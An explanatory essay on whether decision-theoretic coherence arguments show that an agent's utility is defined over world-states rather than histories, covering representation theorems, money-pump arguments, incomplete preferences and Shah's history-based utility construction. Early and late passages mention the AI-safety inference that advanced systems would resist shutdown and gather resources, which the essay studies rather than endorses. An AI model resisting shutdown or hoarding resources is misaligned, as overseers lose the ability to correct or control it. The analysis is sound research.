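# Do coherence arguments show that an agent's utility function is defined over states of the world?

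## Preferences, outcomes and what a coherence argument claims

Coherence arguments in decision theory are meant to show that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will sometimes end up worse off, by its own standards, than it needed to. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An agent that follows the rules behaves as though it gave every possible result a number and always chose the option with the highest average. The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a theory of rational choice for economics. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict what very capable machines would be like.

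Writers on AI safety care about this question because some of them have inferred, partly from coherence arguments, that an advanced AI system would resist shutdown and gather resources. That inference needs a premise about what the system values, and the dispute is over whether such a premise follows from coherence.

### The vocabulary

An *outcome* is one of the things an agent's preferences are about. The modeller chooses the set of outcomes. For someone ordering pizza, they might be toppings; for a traveller, they might be cities, cities together with the money left over, or entire itineraries. Only one outcome in a given set can happen.

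The two kinds of outcome that matter most here are world-states and histories. A *world-state* is a snapshot of the world at one time, which leaves out how the world got there. A *history* (also called a "trajectory" or "universe-history") is a whole sequence of world-states, plus the agent's actions if the modeller includes them. "In San Francisco with $850" is a very coarse description of a world-state. "Left San Francisco with $1,000, drove through San Jose and Berkeley, came home with $850" describes a history. Many histories can end in the same world-state.

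A *lottery* assigns probabilities to outcomes, and the probabilities add up to 1. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes or lotteries from better to worse, with ties allowed. A *utility function* represents such a ranking with numbers: it gives each outcome a number, and a preferred outcome gets a higher one. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If lottery L gives outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂, and so on, then

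EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take its apple and flip a fair coin, giving it one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the gamble is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so the agent should accept. Only the relative sizes of the utilities matter, so doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, leaves every choice the same.

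An agent has a preference ordering over outcomes, which a utility function may or may not be able to represent. If one can, it takes outcomes as inputs, and its outputs represent the ordering. People who ask whether a utility function is "over the agent's preferences" or "over the world" are sometimes confusing what the function represents with what it takes as input. The useful question is what the outcomes are.

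The last term is *policy*, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it could face. A policy covers far more than anyone observes, because most of those situations never come up.

### A circular trip

The standard example of incoherence is an agent that pays to travel in a circle. In the version in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo 2019), the agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If it set out with $1,000, it is now back in San Francisco with $850.

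Take the outcomes to be pairs, a city and a sum of money, and suppose that each leg of the trip reveals a preference for where the agent is going over where it is. Then any utility function that fits the trip has to satisfy

u(San Francisco, $1,000) < u(San Jose, $950) < u(Berkeley, $900) < u(San Francisco, $850).

Together, these preferences imply that the agent prefers San Francisco with $850 to San Francisco with $1,000. An agent that disliked money could have that preference without contradiction. But if we make the ordinary assumption that the agent would rather have more money than less, other things equal, then San Francisco with $1,000 must have the higher utility. No utility function over these pairs of city and money can represent the agent's preferences and also satisfy that assumption.

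A strategy is *dominated* if, by the agent's own preferences, some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. The trip looks dominated because staying at home leaves the agent in the same city with $150 more.

The verdict assumes that the agent was free to stay put, as Ngo notes, that it wants what it is spending, and that it cares only about the final city and the money. A traveller who also wanted the drive has got something for the $150. The assumption about spending is fairly easy to defend, since the money stands for anything the agent could use, including time. The assumption that the route does not matter is much harder to defend, and most of the disagreement about coherence arguments in AI safety stems from it.

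### From the trip to expected utility

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company worked on self-improving AI, brought this kind of example into the discussion of advanced AI. In a 2007 talk (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), he described an agent that drives in circles between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley. He called such a defect a vulnerability, meaning something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. The resources he had in mind were space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), which an agent needs for anything it might want to do.

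Von Neumann and his successors started from axioms, which are conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. Omohundro thought this was a weak starting point for machines, because it is hard to argue that an AI system which developed in some complicated way will obey a particular set of axioms. He found it more convincing to argue that a system which violates them will be worse off for it. The simplest case is an agent that has circular preferences and knows what each choice will bring. He also considered choices with known odds, such as roulette, and choices with unknown odds, such as a horse race. In both, a bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs a set of bets that it will accept and that will lose it money whatever happens. Omohundro concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility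 function for its preferences, a probability distribution for its beliefs, and choices that maximise expected utility.

Omohundro argued that a machine would become free of vulnerabilities by improving itself. Evolution removes only the irrationalities that actually harm an animal; he described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, in a setting evolution had not prepared it for. By contrast, a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for weaknesses before anyone exploited them. In a talk the following year, posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that the system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, provided that doing so does not require giving up too much. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) went further and argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions.

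His examples use different kinds of outcome. In the driving example, the outcomes are places. In the 2007 talk, he also imagined a chess program whose utility is "the total number of games it wins in that future". That total is naturally a feature of a history. A snapshot of the world at the end would determine it only if the snapshot happened to contain a reliable record of the wins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the argument its most widely read form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He credits Omohundro with the remark that someone with circular preferences among cities will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. His own opening example is a diner who pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny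 less.

A loop like this supports a consistent ranking, which is a good deal less than expected utility. Yudkowsky gets the rest in stages. To bring in quantities, he describes a hospital administrator named Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert pays a high price per life in one place while turning down a cheaper rescue in another, he could move the money and save more people. So if he wastes nothing, an observer can describe him as putting a consistent dollar value on a life, even if Robert would never think in those terms. (Options too large for the remaining budget spoil the neatness of this.)

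Yudkowsky brings in probability by adapting the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function over sums of money allows both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip. Suppose heads pays nothing, tails leads to the first choice, and a switch, initially set to the safe option, decides which option the agent gets. Before the flip, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the risky option. If the coin lands tails, the agent now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. The agent would have done better to leave the switch alone, however the coin landed.

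In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these illustrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says that nothing in them would count as a proof for a mathematician. For the real argument he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he does not know how to turn into a simple demonstration. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on the reference site for which he wrote the introduction, gives the general pattern as "consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". The page's claim about AI is that if whatever process made a system so capable has also removed every self-defeating habit that humans could spot, the system will probably look to humans as though it has a consistent utility function.

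Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, separates three parts of the argument that these informal versions combine. The first is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying stated axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The second is a set of arguments that an agent which violates the axioms is open to a guaranteed loss. The third is the premise that advanced AI will avoid such losses. Bales also distinguishes a system that calculates expected utilities from one that merely acts as if it did. He works with the weaker, as-if reading, which is enough for predicting behaviour.

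The premise that AI will avoid such losses is weaker than it sounds. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that an agent will remove a weakness that could cause losses only if it can detect the weakness, the realistic loss is large enough to matter, and the agent is both motivated and able to change its own preferences. Bales adds that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular group preferences even when no director's own preferences are circular, and that boards keep voting this way in fiercely competitive markets. There seems to be some pressure towards coherence, but its strength is unknown.

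### Three claims

But if the pressure is strong and the resulting agent is perfectly coherent, someone might draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the last.

The *first claim* is that some utility function over some set of outcomes fits the agent. The circular trip is consistent with this claim. If the outcomes are whole itineraries, and the paid circuit has a higher utility than a day at home (as it might for a traveller who enjoys the ride), then the agent maximises its utility by taking the trip.

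The *second claim* is that the agent's utility depends only on world-states, and not on the route to them. In the trip example, a history h gets its value from its final state: u(h) = v(final state of h). Driving the circuit and coming home with $850 must then be exactly as good as staying in San Francisco and losing $150. If a state consists only of the final city and the money, and more money is better, such an agent would never pay for the circuit when it could stay put. The second claim therefore rules out behaviour that the first allows. It also implies the first, since a function of final states is one kind of function of histories.

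Omohundro's driving example and Yudkowsky's pizza example both rely on something like the second claim. In the pizza example, the final slice of mushroom pizza counts as the same outcome as the first, whatever happened in between. That is a natural way to describe the case, but it is an assumption made before any theorem applies. Ngo says flatly that no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to be over world-states rather than histories, and that anyone who expects advanced AI to care only about states therefore needs a further argument.

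The *third claim* is that we can say which world-states the agent values, and how much. If a second traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose and stays there, and the second claim is true of this agent, then its choice shows that it prefers San Jose with $950 to San Francisco with $1,000. The choice doesn't show where it would rank Berkeley, or whether it would have paid $60 or $600 for the same ride. Similarly, if Yudkowsky's Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses every one above $600,000, and never meets one in between, then his choices fit a value of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000. More choices would narrow the range. But the traveller's choice is even harder to interpret for an observer who can't assume the second claim, because a single ride to San Jose could mean that the agent likes San Jose or that it likes the ride.

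Yudkowsky himself says that the theorem does not specify which things to value more than others. Bales sees this as the main difficulty in using the argument to make predictions. He argues that until someone constrains the utility functions an AI system could plausibly have, learning that it will act as if maximising expected utility gives no information about what it will do. He adds that these constraints have to come from knowledge about AI.

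## What it takes to show that some utility function exists

The first claim, that some utility function over some set of outcomes fits the agent, is the weakest of the three, but the argument for it still takes two steps. The first step has to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies satisfies a list of axioms. The second is a theorem that derives a utility function from those axioms. Nobody disputes the theorem, but the first step is much harder to defend.

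### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Start with any set of outcomes at all, and consider every lottery that gives positive probability to finitely many of them. If X and Z are two such lotteries, then pX + (1 − p)Z is the compound lottery that gives the agent X with probability p and Z otherwise. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent if both hold. In a modern form, the axioms are:

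- *Completeness*: for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

The agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Another function v represents the same preferences if and only if v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. So the modeller can choose the unit and zero point of u, and the preferences determine the rest.

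The "only if" half means that an agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function over that set of outcomes. For example, the Allais preferences described earlier break independence.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose that a traveller will spend a weekend in one of three cities, and prefers San Francisco to Berkeley and Berkeley to San Jose. Since the unit and zero point are free, set u(San Francisco) = 1 and u(San Jose) = 0. Now offer the traveller a choice between Berkeley for certain and a lottery that gives San Francisco with probability p and San Jose otherwise. When p is close to 1 the traveller takes the lottery, and when p is close to 0 the traveller takes Berkeley. The axioms guarantee a single switching point in between. If the traveller is indifferent at p = 0.7, then

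u(Berkeley) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can use that indifference to predict other choices. Suppose the traveller can choose either a coin flip between Berkeley and San Jose or a 40% chance of San Francisco, with San Jose otherwise. The coin flip has expected utility 0.35 and the alternative has 0.4, so the traveller should take the alternative. We can also show this without utilities by replacing Berkeley in the coin flip with the lottery that the traveller likes equally well. The coin flip then becomes a 35% chance of San Francisco, with San Jose otherwise, which is worse than a 40% chance. If the traveller still picks the coin flip, no utility function over the three cities fits all of these choices.

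The same procedure works when the outcomes aren't cities. Suppose the three outcomes are "San Francisco by the coast road", "San Francisco by the motorway" and "San Jose by the motorway", and the traveller gives the same answers as before. The same steps assign a utility of 1 to the coast road and 0.7 to the motorway to San Francisco. These two trips have different utilities even though they end in the same place, and no axiom forbids this. However, the finer description makes the axioms more demanding, because completeness and the others must now hold for every lottery over journeys, and there are many more journeys than cities.

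### Savage's consequences and Jeffrey's propositions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, a statistician, showed in 1954 how to derive them from preferences as well. His theory has three ingredients: *states*, which are the ways that matters the agent is uncertain about could turn out; *consequences*, which are what the agent ends up with; and *acts*, which are functions from states to consequences. Here is a commuter who doesn't know whether the bridge is open:

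| Act | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | home at six | home at nine |
| Take the train | home at seven | home at seven |

If the commuter's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, there is a probability P(s) for each state and a utility u(c) for each consequence such that the commuter ranks each act f by the sum of P(s)u(f(s)) over all states. The ranking has to cover every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that gets the commuter home at six only if the bridge is closed.

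A "state" in Savage's sense is whatever settles the agent's uncertainty, and it can include facts about the past, the future or the laws of physics. It is easily confused with a world-state, which may well depend on what the agent does. Savage assigns utility to consequences, not to states. A consequence could be a snapshot ("at home at seven") or a whole evening ("read on the train, then got home at seven").

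Savage also assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose that when the bridge is closed, the commuter's family is stuck on the far side, so getting home early is worth much less. Then "home at six" isn't a proper consequence, and the modeller has to split it into "home at six with the family" and "home at six alone". This assumption lets Savage separate beliefs from values. If utility could vary with the state, only the product P(s)u(s, c) would matter to the ranking, and halving a state's probability while doubling every utility in it would leave the ranking unchanged (after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1). An agent that bets heavily on rain might think rain likely, or might have more use for money when it rains.

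Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, dropped the division into states, acts and consequences, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem. Both Savage and Jeffrey treat preferences as basic and derive utility from them, which Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), calls the orthodox view and tries to do without. But in Jeffrey's theory, the preferences are about *propositions*, such as "the bridge is closed", "I drive" or "I get home by seven". If X and Y can't both be true and at least one has positive probability, then

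U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose "I drive and the bridge is open" has probability 0.3 and utility 10, and "I drive and the bridge is closed" has probability 0.1 and utility 2. Then "I drive" has utility (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2)/0.4 = 8. Another theory would call this an expected utility, but Jeffrey treats it as the utility of a less specific proposition.

### Utility without complete worlds

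Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that standard expected utility theory does not require complete worlds underlying these propositions, or a utility function defined on such worlds. He argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", which has three tenets: an agent's beliefs are about worlds, each of which is a complete physical configuration of the universe; utility is a function of worlds; and a computer program could calculate this function, to any accuracy, from a full description of a world.

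His counterexample to the third tenet is an agent that gets 10 if it ever pushes a button, on any day, and −10 if it never does. We can describe a world as a string of digits, one per day, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on every other day. A program can calculate the utility of 0001000… by reading digits until it finds the 1. But if the agent never pushes the button, the string is all zeros and the program never stops, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. So even this simple preference has no computable utility function over worlds.

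The agent can manage without one, because it needs only a probability q for the proposition "I push the button some day". Its expected utility is then 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 that it never pushes, 1/4 that it pushes on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, q falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3; after three days, q is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. As Demski observes, an agent like this would push the button immediately. It never evaluates a complete world. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't even require complete worlds to exist, since a world would be a proposition that settles every question, and the axioms assume that any proposition can be made more specific.

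Demski would go further and replace these axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims in which the agent's expectations only have to be hard to exploit. He admits that in more complicated cases, where delay has some benefit, such an agent could put off the push forever while always expecting to make it eventually.

A reviewer commenting beneath Demski's essay thinks the case is weak. The reviewer agrees that an agent's preferences should be able to refer to things like human welfare without translating them into the terms of current fundamental physics. But Jeffrey and Bolker don't provide a language for the propositions or a rule for revising their utilities after an observation, and the reviewer doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. These are good objections to the theory as a blueprint for an agent, but they don't affect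 the narrower point that an agent can meet a standard set of coherence conditions without having a utility function over worlds of any kind.

In each of these theorems, the modeller supplies the domain before the proof starts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accept any set of outcomes, Savage any suitable set of consequences, and Jeffrey any suitable collection of propositions. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the most thorough recent defence of the axioms, defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about", so if the agent cares about the route, the route is part of the outcome. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point in reinforcement learning terms, that an agent can have a utility function over its whole trajectory. Someone who wants to conclude that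 utility depends only on world-states therefore has to assume it at the start, when choosing the outcomes.

### Theorems about representation and theorems about loss

All three results are representation theorems, and they don't show whether an agent that violates the axioms is worse off for it. A *coherence theorem*, in the sense that writers on AI safety need, would prove that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

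In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved such a theorem. He compared each of the theorems that people usually cite with what the argument requires.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows | Is it about losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The four axioms, with probabilities given | Expected utility | No |
| Savage; Jeffrey–Bolker | Axioms on preferences over acts or propositions | Probabilities and expected utility | No |
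| Cox's theorem | Axioms on degrees of belief | Beliefs that work like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | A sure loss if those beliefs break the rules of probability | Yes, but only for beliefs |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | Any undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probability distribution | Yes |

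Wald's theorem, which Yudkowsky relies on, comes closest. It covers policies that choose an action after each possible observation, and it does connect dominance with expected utility. But it applies only to an agent that already has complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that avoiding dominated strategies would give an agent such preferences. Thornley finds a similar gap in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, where Omohundro overlooks completeness and so treats the absence of cycles as transitivity.

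One commenter objected to the title because every theorem has assumptions, and gave a small coherence theorem in reply. Let A(w, w′) be the amount of money that an agent would pay to switch from world w to world w′, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to switch. The agent is open to a money pump if some series of switches brings it back to where it started with a positive total payment. Suppose that no such series exists, and that A(w₁, w₂) and A(w₂, w₃) are both positive. Then A(w₃, w₁) must be negative, since otherwise the round trip through all three worlds would be a money pump.

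Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it shows only that the agent's preferences aren't circular, which is far weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The commenter had also pointed out that completeness is already built into the notation, because A returns a price for every pair of worlds. In the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they state theorems informally. This disagreement matters little for the first claim, which requires a defense of completeness either way.

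### What money pumps can establish

People usually defend an axiom with a *money-pump argument*, which describes a series of offers that would lead an agent violating the axiom to pay for something it could have kept for free. These arguments are more delicate than the popular examples suggest, as Gustafsson shows with cups of coffee. Let A, B and C be cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar. You want to keep your sugar intake down and can't taste a difference of one lump, so you prefer A to B and B to C. But you also have a sweet tooth and can taste a difference of two lumps, so you prefer C to A.

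In the standard money pump, you start with A and are offered C for A, then B for C, and finally A⁻ for B, where A⁻ is A minus a small sum of money. If you accept every trade, you have paid to end up with what you started with. But the pump fails if you know about all three offers in advance. You can then predict that you would accept the last one, so trading C for B would leave you with A⁻, and you prefer C. You therefore accept the first trade, refuse the second, and keep C without paying anything.

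Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. You can first take A⁻ or wait. If you wait, you can take B or wait again. If you wait again, you can choose between C and A. At the last stage you would take C, so the second stage is really a choice between B and C, and you would take B. The first stage is therefore really a choice between A⁻ and B, and you take A⁻ if the sum is small enough. Because you foresaw your later choices, you paid for A when you could have had it for free by waiting.

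The repaired argument relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options it has already passed up. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post by a reader of the book, objects that an agent could look at the whole tree beforehand and remember what it had turned down. Gustafsson already grants this objection to the simple pump. It is more serious as an objection to separability, which he spends a chapter defending against appeals to agents that make a plan and stick to it.

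Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Bales illustrates why it falls short with an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. The agent will pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten chance of C, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. Each penny reduces the risk of C, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, however extravagant the payment looks. A system built to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. So even if all of Gustafsson's other arguments succeed, avoiding sure losses doesn't require a utility function that assigns a single real number to each outcome. Bales suggests treating continuity as a simplifying assumption, or using one of the formal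 models that do without it.

Bales also doubts that a theoretically possible pump would put much pressure on a real system. An adversary would have to know the system's preferences and control the goods that the pump uses, and such an adversary could often use fraud, force or better information instead. Consistent preferences don't protect against those. Consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and so is behaving exactly as if one had calculated them. And a system with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the successor prefers A to C, then the successor will pay to replace C with A, even though the original system prefers C. Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, that advanced AI will come closer to maximising expected utility than it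 otherwise would have, mainly in the situations it is likely to meet.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between X and Y without being indifferent between them, so completeness is not trivial, even though the agent has to take one or the other. Suppose someone is offered either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the offer of the egg would make them prefer that offer. It probably wouldn't, in which case they have a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and their preferences are incomplete.

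No utility function can represent a gap of this kind. Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. A utility function would therefore have to give B the same utility as both A and A⁻. A and A⁻ would then have equal utility, which contradicts the agent's preference for A.

A set of functions can represent an agent with incomplete preferences. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau drops completeness from a standard system of axioms that combines Savage's states with lotteries. The agent is then represented by a set of expected utilities in which the value of a consequence may vary from state to state. At least one member of the set must consist of a probability distribution and a utility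 function that doesn't depend on the state. To make every member like that, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that a consequence is worth the same in every state. So giving up completeness also weakens the separation of beliefs from values that Savage achieved.

Thornley takes the money pump for completeness from the philosopher Ruth Chang and from Gustafsson. The agent starts with A. It can swap A for B, and if it does, it can then swap B for A⁻. None of its preferences rules out either swap, so it might make both and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. One commenter proposed to complete the coherence argument by saying that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, the exploiter will swap them in whichever direction makes the pump work, and the agent has no grounds to object.

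But the agent's preferences don't force it to make either swap, and Thornley describes a policy that blocks the pump. The agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy may swap the egg for the album, but it will then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because that is worse than the egg it turned down. Thornley shows that the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

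To prove this, suppose the agent gives up X to reach a choice between Y and Z. Since it can see ahead, it would do so only if at least one of them is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires the agent to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then it would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore X to Z, so both later options would be worse than X and it would never have given X up.

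The policy violates separability, since it makes the second choice depend on an option that is no longer available. That would be a serious problem if the question were whether the agent is ideally rational, as it is for Gustafsson. But a prediction about AI requires a reason to think that capable systems won't use such a policy. It's hard to see what that reason would be, since the policy doesn't make them worse off by their own standards. This also weakens the arguments for other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

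### Whether the gaps would last

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once held that agents with incomplete preferences needn't lose anything, but he and David Lorell argued the opposite in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They describe two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. So John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair therefore has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

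The two can do better with a randomised contract. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Without a contract, they veto every swap and end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. Now suppose they toss a coin once, at the start. On heads, John permanently gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy. On tails, David permanently gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Averaged over the toss, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, anchovy half the time and pepperoni a quarter of the time. Both prefer this, because the contract replaces some mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged. Whichever way the coin lands, the pair no longer has the gaps it started with. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with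 incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete ones.

Thornley answered in the comments that the pair loses out only because it considers each swap in isolation. An agent that can see a path from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni will take it without any contract. An agent that can't see the path won't know that it is missing anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer or a training process could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but says this depends on which opportunities are likely to arise. Suppose there is an even chance that choosing A will turn out to be the mistake (because choosing B would have led to an improved A) and an even chance that choosing B will. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so completing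 its preferences gains nothing.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this kind of reply into a set of theorems. He distinguishes two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic*, which is a stricter standard, if it never in fact accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. For example, an agent that trades only when it strictly prefers what it is offered will never trade its way from the egg to an egg minus a dollar. But it will also refuse to swap the egg for the album, even when it could then swap the album for an egg plus a dollar.

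Petersen's rule tells the agent to look at the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, and to pick any of these that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent with this rule is opportunistic even if its preferences are incomplete or intransitive, as long as they contain no cycles with at least one strict preference. The result covers agents that choose the best-looking plan afresh at each step and agents that reason backwards from their own predicted choices. It also extends to uncertainty, but for agents that choose afresh, this requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Petersen doesn't need that condition for agents that reason backwards.

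So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences. But a rule like this might still complete the preferences in practice. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, it will reliably turn down the egg minus a dollar, just as if it preferred the album. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. He argues that it doesn't arise when the agent knows its decision tree, because what looks like a new preference is only the agent carrying out a plan it picked arbitrarily. When the tree turns out to be bigger than the agent realised, some trammelling can occur, but he proves a limit on it. He considers options that fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If the tree contains no chance events, the choice always stays arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes, however many choices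 the agent faces.

In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this avoids the problem by definition. If the agent picks one plan at the outset and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, he argued, all the trammelling has happened at time zero. For his purposes, which concern shutting down AI systems, the gap has to show up in the agent's behavior. Petersen replied that an agent choosing among A, B and a slightly improved A might take B today and the improved A tomorrow, which a strict preference for B would rule out. They did not settle the disagreement. Petersen had not yet proved anything about agents that also meet the further conditions in Thornley's work on shutdown, and Wentworth left open whether a capable agent's gaps could remain visible in a world full of opportunities to trade.

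Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a preference is. Bales, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose and wants only to model behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes, though he doesn't argue the point at length. Thornley wants to know how the agent decides. Whether an agent has a preferential gap depends on how it would respond to many possible offers, including ones with a dollar added or taken away, and most of those offers are never made. An agent that swaps the egg for the album and then stops looks the same, to someone who sees only that trade, as an agent whose utility function ranks the album higher.

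## Why any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories

Suppose someone closes every gap in the case for the axioms, so that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must have a utility function over some set of outcomes. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that if the outcomes are histories, this places no limits on how the agent behaves, because every way of behaving maximises some utility function over histories.

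Shah was responding to a two-step argument. The first step, familiar from Arbital's page, is that a system much smarter than we are will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. The second is that expected utility maximisers are dangerous, so the system will be dangerous. He accepted the first step and rejected the second.

### A utility function made from a policy

Take any policy at all, and give the agent a point whenever it does what the policy would have done:

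U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a whole history is the total number of points earned in it. An agent that follows the policy gets a point at every step, so no higher total is possible over the same number of steps.

For example, suppose a robot can twitch or rest, and has two steps in which to do it. Its policy is to twitch first, and then to do the opposite of whatever it did at the first step. The four possible histories get these scores:

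| First step | Second step | Points | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Rest | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Twitch | Twitch | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Rest | Twitch | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Rest | Rest | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The robot produces the top history. If something makes it rest at the first step, it still gets the second-step point, because the policy covers that situation too. The robot can face three situations (the start, after a twitch and after a rest) with two actions in each, so there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Each policy has a table like this one, with its own behaviour at the top. Someone who learns only that the robot maximises a utility function over these histories can't rule out any of the eight.

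The same recipe works for the circular trip. The traveller gets one point for each of the three legs, so the full circuit is worth 3, while anyone who stays at home for the first leg can get at most 2. The traveller doesn't have to enjoy the drive, and money doesn't appear in the function. A second lap costs another $150 and earns another three points, and the traveller can continue until the money runs out without choosing a history it ranks below another available one. The contradiction in the original example depended on the traveller coming back to San Francisco. But a history only gets longer, so an agent whose outcomes are histories never returns to an earlier outcome.

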